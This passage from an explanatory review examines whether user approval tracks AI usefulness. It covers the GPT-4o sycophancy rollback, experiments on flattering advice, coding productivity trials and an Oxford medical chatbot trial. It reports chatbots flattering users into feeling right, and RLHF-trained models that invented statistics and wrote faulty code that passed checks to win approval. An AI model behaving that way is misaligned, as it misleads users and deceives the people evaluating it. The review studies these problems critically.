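The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This was reasonable, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The update also changed how the model used newer data and its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably increased the shift toward sycophancy.

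An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.7 on the main signal and 0.5 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has a weight of 10%, the candid answer wins by 0.68 to 0.54. At 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.66 to 0.62. The flattering answer wins whenever the weight is above one third, even though the scores on each signal stay the same.

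### What OpenAI knew before launch

OpenAI checked the update in four ways. It ran offline evaluations, which are fixed tests of skills such as mathematics, coding and chat, and separate safety evaluations. Experienced staff talked to the model at length. Finally, the company ran an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users.

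The offline results generally looked good, and so did the A/B test. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, that the company narrowed many candidate versions to a handful and tested those on users. Four employees told them that users preferred the answers of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

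Some staff who tested the model by hand said it felt slightly off. OpenAI says the testers worried more about its tone and style, and that none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal testing.

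OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although its published guidelines for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy. Its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

| Question | Evidence before launch | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do users approve of the answers? | Thumbs and side-by-side choices in the A/B test | Favourable |
| Do they keep using the chatbot? | Usage patterns in the A/B test | Favourable |
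| Are they better off? | Only indirect: staff impressions, and safety tests of answers on topics such as suicide and health | Some staff uneasy |

The A/B test was a poor safeguard against flattery. OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and then used the same kind of ratings to check it, so flattery would improve the result at both stages. Return visits are also ambiguous. OpenAI's spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company tracks them because they show that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to, but people may also come back because it flatters them.

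OpenAI therefore had to choose between favourable numbers and the impressions of a few colleagues. It released the update because the users who had tried the model liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. The right choice was less clear at the time. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, estimated that OpenAI could check hundreds of signals before a release, and noted that odd models are common in development and hard to diagnose by feel.

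### The rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained about unearned praise. When one user mockingly asked about opening a café for soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday the company had decided the model's behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the system prompt late that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it started restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

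OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April. The company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

The restored version, from late March, was also sycophantic, though less so. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this included the March version. The company kept it because reverting further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

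OpenAI then changed its release process. Behavioural problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality can now block a launch, even if the A/B test results are good. The company promised to test for sycophancy before release, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and explain the known limitations of small updates. It had already said in its first account that it would weight feedback towards long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is still a measure of approval, but people report it when they know more about what the advice led to, as with the hindsight ratings in the experiments by Liang and colleagues.

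### What can be learned from one incident

The complaints show that some users disliked the flattery, so OpenAI did not simply override users' wishes for their own good when it withdrew the update. A person may enjoy one compliment and press thumbs-up, then find that the chatbot praises every idea they have, which makes its praise worthless. Approval of single answers can therefore differ from people's opinion of the chatbot as a whole. It is unclear how many users came to dislike the update, because those who complained in public were not a representative sample. OpenAI's accounts also give no figures for the size, length or results of the A/B test.

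This incident shows that a model can do well on offline tests, immediate approval and return visits and still behave in a way its developer finds unacceptable, but a single incident doesn't show how often this happens. Updates that pass the same checks and cause no trouble don't lead to public explanations, so the known cases are a biased sample.

The incident also does not isolate the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal, because OpenAI changed several things at once. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams blamed the weight given to exchanges that users had liked, but the company has not described an experiment that removed only that signal.

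The incident also doesn't provide a measure of harm. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The April update was available for only a few days, while the conversations they describe took place over months and with other versions. These cases are a serious reason to study the effects of sycophancy, but they can't be attributed to this update, and they don't show what would have happened to these people without ChatGPT.

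### Experiments on advice about quarrels

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), published in the journal Science, reports three randomised experiments that measured what flattery does to people, with 2,405 participants in total. The October 2025 preprint of the same title reported two experiments, with 1,604 participants.

The researchers first tested how often 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, endorsed what a user had done. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The technology news site The Decoder reproduces a case in which someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular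 human reply explained that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

On 3,027 requests for more general advice, people endorsed the user's actions 39% of the time, and the models did so 48% more. That figure could mean either a relative increase, to about 58%, or a gap of 48 percentage points. The human replies came from popular Reddit answers and professional advice columnists, so they mainly reflect American norms.

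In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts in which Reddit users had judged the person to be wrong. Each participant read a reply that either endorsed the person's actions or disapproved of them. The first experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like. The second, added since the preprint, varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written the reply.

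The third experiment was closer to ordinary use. Participants recalled a real conflict from their lives and discussed it over eight turns with a model that the researchers had set up to be either sycophantic or not. The sycophantic version endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models did.

The table gives the estimated effect of the sycophantic replies compared with the disapproving ones, in points on a seven-point scale.

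| Participants' rating | Imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, source varied (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| I would try to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| The response was of high quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| I would use this source again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

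In every experiment, participants gave better ratings to the replies that made them less willing to apologise or change their behaviour. In the live chat, this willingness was about 10% lower in the sycophantic group, while quality ratings were about 9% higher. In messages to the other person in the conflict, about 75% of participants who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received sycophantic ones.

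The effects were smaller in the live chat than in the imagined conflicts, perhaps because people already have firm views about their own quarrels. But the live-chat effects appeared after a single conversation, and the researchers had deliberately asked about fairly minor conflicts.

Every participant got either endorsement or disapproval, so part of the difference between the groups may come from the disapproving model making people more apologetic. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral condition because people often took neutral replies as agreement. The experiments also had no group without a chatbot, so they can't show whether a sycophantic chatbot leaves people worse off than asking nobody.

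Willingness to repair a relationship is also a proxy for a person's interests. Apologising is probably good for most people who have behaved badly towards a friend. But in the live chat the model had only the participant's account, and some participants may have been right not to apologise. Nobody followed up with them to find out whether their relationships improved. Trials that track well-being over weeks come closer to measuring whether people benefit.

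### When approval rises and accuracy does not

Participants in these experiments disagreed with the models, or with Reddit, about a matter of judgement. An older study, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), used questions with known answers. The researchers trained small models to win approval, then checked whether people approved more correct answers or just more answers regardless of correctness.

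In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests on it. Each task used 250 problems. The researchers paid participants more for correct decisions.

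They trained the question-answering model once with rewards from a model trained on Chatbot Arena votes and once with rewards from a model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments. They had too few human judgements of programs, so they imitated how the students checked code by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests. The last column covers only problems that the models got wrong both before and after training.

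| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers that people approved |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but accuracy hardly improved. The trained models made their errors harder to spot. One invented statistics to support a wrong answer, and an evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing. Faulty programs became harder to read and passed the tests the students wrote. When the researchers rewarded correctness itself, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often, so the problem was the reward rather than the training method.

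The percentages can't be applied to present chatbots, because the models had about seven billion parameters and are now several generations old, and because three minutes is not long to check a text of several thousand words. But the experiment reveals that evaluators had no way to notice they were approving more false answers, and so would not have complained. The GPT-4o episode does not reveal this problem, because the flattery was visible in the answers and users noticed it within a weekend.

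### Sycophancy since GPT-4o

GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default in August 2025, was less sycophantic. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI cut the share of sycophantic responses from 14.5% to under 6%. These figures depend on the prompts and on what counts as sycophantic, so they don't measure how often ordinary users receive flattery.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025 for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. About 0.076%, or one in 1,300, had a severe potential to distort beliefs, for example because Claude had confirmed a delusion. Where that potential was at least moderate, the most common cause was sycophantic validation. Some users later said they regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted for them.

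In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate between late 2024 and late 2025, those with a moderate or severe potential for distortion received more thumbs-up ratings than average. OpenAI had added the same kind of signal to its training. The comparison is observational, and subject matter could explain part of the difference. These conversations are often about relationships, while many others are about software, where the code either works or fails.

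A Claude model also classified the transcripts, and two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. The classifier's ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, which is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, because a transcript seldom shows what a user did next.

These studies cover models from 2025 or earlier, so they don't show how sycophantic the leading models of October 2026 are. They do suggest that sycophancy persisted after the rollback and also affected models from companies other than OpenAI.

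### The case for listening to users

Approval still gives some information about quality. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, people's ratings correlated at 0.49 with whether a program was correct. Two people's ratings of the same program correlated at only 0.63, so correctness explained a good part of what they agreed on. Approval is likely to be a better guide when people can check an answer themselves, and before a developer trains a model to win approval.

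People may also value a friendly chatbot for good reasons. Someone might want sympathy before criticism after a break-up, and may know that the chatbot is taking their side. When OpenAI released GPT-5, some users found it cold and felt that they had lost a friend. The company later let customers choose a personality, such as "candid" or "friendly". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. The message, they report, was linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

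In Cheng and colleagues' first experiment, however, a warm tone had no significant effect on whether participants thought they were in the right or wanted to make amends. Nor did it significantly raise their ratings of quality or their wish to return, whereas endorsement raised both. A developer could therefore make a chatbot kind without making it agree with everyone, but should expect some users to prefer one that does.

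## Programmers: test scores, preferences and time saved compared

Programmers can test the code a model gives them, so their approval should be a fairly good guide to its usefulness. *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) checked this by comparing benchmark scores, programmers' preferences and their productivity for the same models.

### How RealHumanEval worked

The researchers asked 243 people to solve programming problems in an online editor. About 80% were computer science students, and two-thirds used AI for coding at least once a week. After a practice problem, each person had 35 minutes to complete as many tasks as possible. The 17 tasks included solving short algorithmic puzzles (mostly from the HumanEval benchmark), rearranging tables of data, and completing or changing existing code. A solution counted as correct if it passed hidden tests.

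The researchers randomly assigned participants to work without AI, with autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types, or with a chat window beside the editor. The control group, which had no AI, contained 39 people. Two open models from Meta, CodeLlama 7B and the larger CodeLlama 34B, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 each powered one autocomplete group and one chat group. The researchers added a chat group with GPT-4o when that model came out, so assignment to that group was not random. The models saw a task's description only if the participant typed it in.

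The study measured preference by how often participants accepted autocomplete suggestions (11.3% of 5,204) and how often they copied code from chat replies (35.8% of 1,055). Afterwards, participants rated the assistant's helpfulness from 1 to 10. The time and helpfulness columns in the table combine autocomplete and chat. People without AI took an average of 400 seconds per task.

| Model | Time per task, compared with no AI | Suggestions accepted | Chat replies copied from | Helpfulness |
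|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | +10 seconds | 9% | 29% | 4.2 |
| CodeLlama 34B | −64 seconds | 5% | 27% | 3.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | −78 seconds | 15% | 35% | 5.1 |
| GPT-4o (chat only) | −60 seconds | – | – | 6.9 |

Only the time saved with GPT-3.5 was statistically significant. No group completed significantly more tasks than the control group, which is unsurprising in such a short session. People completed 3.6 tasks on average, so saving a minute on each would free up about four minutes, less than the six minutes a typical task took.

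### Higher benchmark scores and faster work

HumanEval measures how often a model's own code solves a puzzle. The chat version of CodeLlama 34B scored 19% higher on it than the 7B version, and people using it finished tasks 22.8% faster. GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than CodeLlama 34B, but people using it were only 8.3% faster. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 did not differ significantly. Mozannar and colleagues conclude that productivity tends to rise with benchmark scores, but not in proportion, and that beyond some point a higher score may bring little practical benefit.

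The direction of this result is more certain than the relative size of the two gains. The 95% confidence intervals run from 2.8% to 38.7% for the first gain in speed and from −11.2% to 24.6% for the second. The data are therefore compatible with gains of 3% and 13%, which would be roughly proportional to the benchmark scores.

The benefit also depended on the kind of task. Participants with AI were 26.3% faster at rearranging data and 17.1% faster at working with existing code, but 11.4% slower at algorithmic puzzles. The researchers treat these differences as suggestive. If they are real, the models helped least with the kind of problem that HumanEval tests. HumanEval gives a model the full description and tests its code, whereas participants had to explain the puzzle, read the reply and fix any mistakes, which may take longer than writing a short function themselves.

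### Did preferences predict productivity?

CodeLlama 34B saved people about a minute per task and CodeLlama 7B saved them no time, yet people accepted and copied less of the 34B model's code and rated that model less helpful. Judging by their comments, the 34B model seems to have annoyed people in ways that didn't noticeably slow them down. In the autocomplete groups, 54% of comments about it complained that it lacked context, for example by suggesting code in the wrong programming language, compared with 32% for the 7B model. In the chat groups, the 34B model's replies took about ten seconds, twice as long as the other models' replies.

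Mozannar and colleagues conclude that preferences did not correlate with performance, but the evidence for this comes mostly from one model. Among the three models with both preference signals, GPT-3.5 ranked first on acceptance, copying and time saved, and only the two CodeLlama models changed order between measures. That swap gives a rank correlation of 0.5, but three models are far too few to distinguish any correlation from chance. The CodeLlama models' acceptance rates also did not differ significantly. The study therefore gives an example of people preferring a less useful assistant, but it doesn't show that preferences are unrelated to usefulness.

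Whether programmers kept a suggestion after accepting it matched productivity better. The researchers checked whether accepted suggestions were still in the code 15, 30 and 60 seconds later. Those from CodeLlama 34B and GPT-3.5 survived more often than those from CodeLlama 7B. Programmers often accept a suggestion just to see it properly formatted, then delete it, so survival reflects their judgement after they have had time to check the code. The hindsight ratings in Liang and colleagues' experiments had a similar advantage.

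Replacing the programmer's judgement with a model's would add more error. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* tested 13 judge models, and even the best judge matched people's preferences only 6% to 18% above chance. In coding chats, the judges favored longer explanations, while people preferred shorter ones.

RealHumanEval was too small to detect modest differences between models. It planned for 50 people per group but got about 30, so it combined the autocomplete and chat groups for each model. Task times had a standard deviation of 153 seconds. If people's average times varied by that much, the true difference between two groups of 30 would have to be about 110 seconds, more than a quarter of the control group's average, to have an 80% chance of showing up as significant. The lack of a significant difference between GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 is therefore weak evidence that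 they were equally useful.

The models date from 2023 and 2024 and could only suggest code or answer questions. Many programmers now use agents that edit files and run code themselves, so the time savings don't apply to current tools.

### The speed-up that developers felt

Professional work usually takes longer than six minutes and involves code the programmer already knows. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied such work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in mature projects they had worked on for an average of five years.

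The developers chose the tasks, which were then randomly assigned to be done with or without AI allowed. Every developer therefore worked under both conditions, which matters in a small trial, where a few fast programmers could otherwise distort the comparison. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

Beforehand, the developers predicted that AI would reduce their time by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated a 20% reduction. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39% longer.

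These experienced developers were wrong about whether AI had helped them with their own work. A developer knows roughly how long a task took but never sees how long the same task would have taken without AI. Work that feels easier may also seem quicker, although the trial doesn't establish that this caused the error. Becker and colleagues examined 21 features of the setting that might have contributed to the slowdown, including the projects' size and quality standards and the developers' experience with AI tools.

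The trial measured how early-2025 tools affected a particular group of developers. Its result is no longer a good estimate of how AI affects them.

### METR's follow-up and the missing tasks

In August 2025 METR began a larger trial with newer tools. METR (2026) reported results in February for 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers returning from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new recruits, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

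Both results are consistent with no effect, and METR considers both unreliable, mainly because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One admitted avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

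A trial can understate the benefit of AI if developers hold back the tasks on which it helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI, and AI would save 60% of the time on three of them and nothing on the other seven. The true saving is 18 hours out of 100, or 18%. If the developer holds back those three tasks, the measured saving is zero.

METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI. Some participants were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, so they had trouble saying how long a task had taken. Some also said that the quality of the finished work differed depending on whether AI was allowed.

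METR concludes that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but that its data are very weak evidence of how much. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the speedup from recent models as "material" and says it was likely larger than the raw results suggest.

This reading relies partly on developers' expectations, which the 2025 trial showed could be badly wrong. A developer who refuses to work without AI strongly prefers it, but that alone doesn't show how much time it saves. Still, developers probably have some idea of which tasks AI is good at, even if they overestimate the average saving. If so, holding those tasks back would bias the result in the direction METR describes.

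METR is considering other designs. Giving everyone fixed tasks, as in RealHumanEval, would stop people from choosing which tasks to submit. Allowing AI on either all or none of a person's tasks would mean fewer tasks are withheld, but it would put off even more developers who don't want to work without AI.

METR has also run a survey that asks separately about speed and about the value of what people produce. METR (2026) considers surveys a useful complement to other evidence, but flawed because people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately. Speed and value can differ when AI leads people to take on work they would otherwise have skipped, since finishing a task ten times faster adds little value if nobody needed it.

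### Twice as many pull requests

Companies often count pull requests instead of measuring time. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to a program, which other people usually review before the author merges it into the main version. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told engineers to double their merged pull requests within twelve months by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

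The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Some of this increase could have happened without AI, so the researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and adjusted for changes over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed. By this method, output rose about 12% when a developer adopted AI and kept growing with use, reaching 1.46 times the earlier level by April 2026.

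Developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, so this was not a randomised trial. Productive developers may use AI more, which would make heavy use look more effective than it is. The researchers' estimates of a single average effect of adoption ranged from an increase of about 14% to one of 42%, depending on the method, and the two lowest estimates were not significant at the 5% level. The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools, so He and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound for the industry.

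The researchers found little sign that developers were splitting their work into smaller pull requests, which they can do to meet a target once managers set one. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and new features and bug fixes grew faster than pull requests overall. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. None of these checks measures what the added code was worth.

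The gains also depended on the age of the code. Adopting AI was associated with 44% more pull requests in projects started since 2022, but only 12% more in older ones, an increase that was not statistically significant. This fits the slowdown METR measured in mature projects, although the company's newer projects also used more modern technology.

### The cost to reviewers

When AI saves a programmer time, it can create work for someone else. At the company, the number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. AI reviewers took over much of the work, increasing their coverage from about 19% to 84%.

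After the target was set, pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer from the first human review to merging than comparable ones by the same author. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed roughly flat, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But some defects don't lead to reversals, and the reversal rate doesn't measure whether the code will be harder to maintain.

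It is unclear how common this decline in review is elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed AI-assisted pull requests less often than other pull requests, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The review rate for other pull requests stayed at about 80%. The gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so a few people who submit many AI-assisted changes may account for much of it.

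### From lines of code to finished software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the effect of AI beyond merged pull requests, which aren't yet software that anyone uses. They studied public activity by more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for hosting code, and matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier. They avoided controls from the same year because those developers might have been using AI privately.

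The table shows estimated changes 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. Interactive agents, such as Claude Code, write and edit code alongside the developer. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a release is a packaged version of a program.

| What the researchers counted | Autocomplete | Interactive agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
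| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

Interactive agents therefore appear to make developers more than eight times as productive when measured by lines of code, but 20% more productive when measured by releases. AI may write wordier code, which would exaggerate the effect on lines, but this can't explain why releases increased much less than commits. The effects of autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents add up to a 180% increase in commits and about a 30% increase in releases.

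Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by treating software production as a chain in which people still have to do part of the work at each stage. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and human effort at the next. An elasticity this low means that more code is a poor substitute for someone's time to test, review or release it. If output at one stage grows by a factor A while human effort at the next stays the same, their estimates imply that output at the next stage grows by a factor of

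(0.75 × A⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

With autocomplete, lines of code grew by a factor of 3.28. From this, the formula predicts a 55% increase in files, and the measured increase was 51%. Applying the formula again at each later stage gives increases of 30%, 19%, 13% and, for releases, 9%, where the measured increase was 10%. Even if the amount of code grew without limit, the formula predicts that the number of files would rise by only 59%.

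The researchers chose the numbers in the formula to fit the autocomplete results, so the match isn't independent evidence for their explanation. Agents exceed the formula's limit, with a 187% increase in files, because they can also do some of the later-stage work. The bottleneck may therefore ease as agents take over more of the process.

This study wasn't randomised either, and developers may adopt a tool just as they become busier. To check for this, the researchers applied the same method to two tools without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, but commits rose 23% after developers adopted Docker, which packages software so that it runs on different computers. The increase after adopting interactive agents was much larger, so busier periods are unlikely to explain all of it.

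The estimate for releases is less certain. It covers only developers who had released something in the weeks before adoption, and it varies by tool, from 29% for Claude Code to about zero for OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's own interactive agent. The percentages in the table give every developer equal weight. Commits rose by 217% for the least active quarter of developers but by 62% for the most active, so total work grew by a smaller percentage than the table's averages.

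Estimates can also differ widely at the same stage of the chain. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) estimated that AI wrote 29% of Python functions in the United States, but that this had raised quarterly code contributions by only 3.6%. This study and Demirer's detected AI use and estimated its effect in different ways, so the stage at which researchers measure the benefit is only one reason why results vary.

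### More apps, but no more use

Demirer and colleagues also checked whether people were using more new software. The number of new apps in Apple's App Store rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before mid-2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. The researchers measured use in the first three months after launch by counting ratings, since Apple doesn't publish downloads. Total ratings for new apps stayed roughly flat, and the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. Total use of new apps also didn't increase in Google's Android store or the Chrome browser's store, where the researchers could count downloads.

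The additional apps may be worse, or people may have trouble finding good ones among so many, and the data can't separate these explanations. The data also leave out software that companies build for their own use, on which programmers may save a lot of time.

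## The Oxford medical advice trial: accurate models, no better decisions

Unlike programmers, people who ask a chatbot about a pain usually can't test the answer. Even so, 32% of American adults had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year, according to a poll cited in *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models direct patients to care. Bean and colleagues, an Oxford-led team, ran a randomised trial to test whether chatbots help people make better medical decisions.

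### How the trial worked

Three doctors developed ten scenarios about common conditions, ranging from hay fever to a brain haemorrhage, and revised each one until they agreed on the right level of care. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. The scenarios included irrelevant details about the patient's life, so participants had to work out which facts mattered. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain each patient's symptoms.

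The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024 and asked them to imagine being the patient. They randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, Cohere's Command R+ (which searches the web before answering) or, as a control, any source they would normally use at home. Most people in the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the NHS's.

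For each scenario, participants chose the service they needed: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, accident and emergency, or an ambulance. They also named every condition they considered relevant, and their answer counted as correct if at least one condition was on the doctors' list. The list for the headache scenario includes meningitis, so a participant could get the exact cause wrong and still be marked correct. Each person completed at most two scenarios, and the researchers collected 600 responses per group.

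### Models alone and people with models

The researchers also gave each scenario and the same two questions directly to the models. The table compares the models' answers with those of the participants who used them. The margins are 95% confidence intervals, and those for the models alone are based on 600 responses per model.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% ± 1.8 | 99.2% ± 0.7 | 90.8% ± 2.3 |
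| Participant named a relevant condition | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right level of care | 64.7% ± 3.8 | 48.8% ± 4.0 | 55.5% ± 4.0 |
| Participant chose the right level of care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants with chatbots did significantly worse at this than the control group, though the abstract describes them as "no better than the control group" on both questions. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, with an interval from 1.45 to 2.13. If 34% of chatbot users' responses were correct, that ratio implies about 48% for the control group. The control group also named more of the serious "red flag" conditions.

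The four groups did not differ significantly in how often participants chose the right level of care. Overall, they chose correctly in 43.0% of cases (±2 points), compared with the 20% expected from guessing. Each comparison between a chatbot and the control group has a margin of error of nearly six points, so a small benefit or a small harm remains possible. Participants in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

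The models could help participants much less with choosing the level of care than with diagnosis. They chose the right level in 56.3% of cases on average, so even participants who passed on every detail and followed the advice exactly would have gained only about 13 percentage points. For Llama 3, the difference between the model alone and its users was not statistically significant.

People who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend chatbots to friends and family for medical purposes, even though their decisions were no better. The other two chatbots didn't have this effect. Asking users for their opinion would therefore have overstated the benefit of GPT-4o.

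### Where the right answer got lost

Participants had to describe their symptoms, the chatbot had to suggest a relevant condition, and the participants then had to recognise it. Bean and colleagues searched the conversations for conditions the chatbots mentioned. GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% of conversations, Llama 3 in 67.0% and Command R+ in 73.2%, each with a margin of error of about six points.

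Out of 100 cases, the models named a relevant condition in about 95 when given the full scenario and in about 69 when talking to a participant, and participants gave a correct final answer in fewer than 35. More of the loss came after the model had mentioned a condition than before. The drop from 95 to 69 may be partly due to what participants asked for, because the models working alone were explicitly asked to name conditions, whereas a participant might only ask what to do.

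The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were on the doctors' list. Participants named an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, and 38.7% of these were on the list. Random picks from the chatbots' suggestions would have been right about 34% of the time, so participants were only slightly better than chance at telling good suggestions from bad.

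To see what went wrong earlier in the conversations, the researchers read 30 of them, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in seven of those the participant added symptoms later. One participant with the gallstones scenario told Command R+ about severe stomach pains but didn't say where the pain was or how often it came, and the chatbot suggested indigestion.

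The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, a model started with a correct suggestion but added wrong ones as the participant gave more details. In two others, a model focused on a minor phrase in the message, such as "Saudi Arabia". One model recommended calling Triple Zero, the Australian emergency number, although the participants were in Britain. Some participants got the conversation back on track after an error, including one whose kidney stone symptoms Llama 3 had at first misread.

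How people asked questions also mattered. Several participants asked mostly narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which gave the chatbot little opportunity to raise anything else. One participant explained their choice by saying the AI had seemed confident.

### Two descriptions of one headache

Two participants asked GPT-4o about the same headache scenario and got opposite advice. *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, reproduces both exchanges. One participant described a terrible headache, a neck too stiff to look down and pain from light. GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and recommended rest in a dark, quiet room. The other wrote that they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and also mentioned a stiff neck and trouble with light. GPT-4o told them to seek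 emergency care.

The descriptions are similar, but only the second mentions that the headache came on suddenly, which is a warning sign. GPT-4o could have asked the first participant how the headache began. In *Medical chatbots*, Thomas Lumley (2026) acknowledges that some people might think it unfair to blame the chatbot for a detail the participant left out, but he answers that doctors learn which questions to ask, as do statisticians, lawyers and plumbers. He also notes that the first participant had mentioned a stiff neck, which is another warning sign.

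Two conversations can't prove that the wording caused the difference, since a chatbot may answer the same message differently the next time. They do show the risk of a chatbot answering without asking questions first. An OpenAI spokesperson told the New York Times that current ChatGPT models are about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question as the version in the trial. Laypeople interviewed for *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) valued such questions even when they delayed the answer by several turns, but the interviews didn't test whether the questions lead to better decisions.

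### Would cheaper tests have predicted the failure?

Bean and colleagues looked at two common ways of testing medical chatbots without recruiting people. They added these comparisons after registering the trial, to help explain its results.

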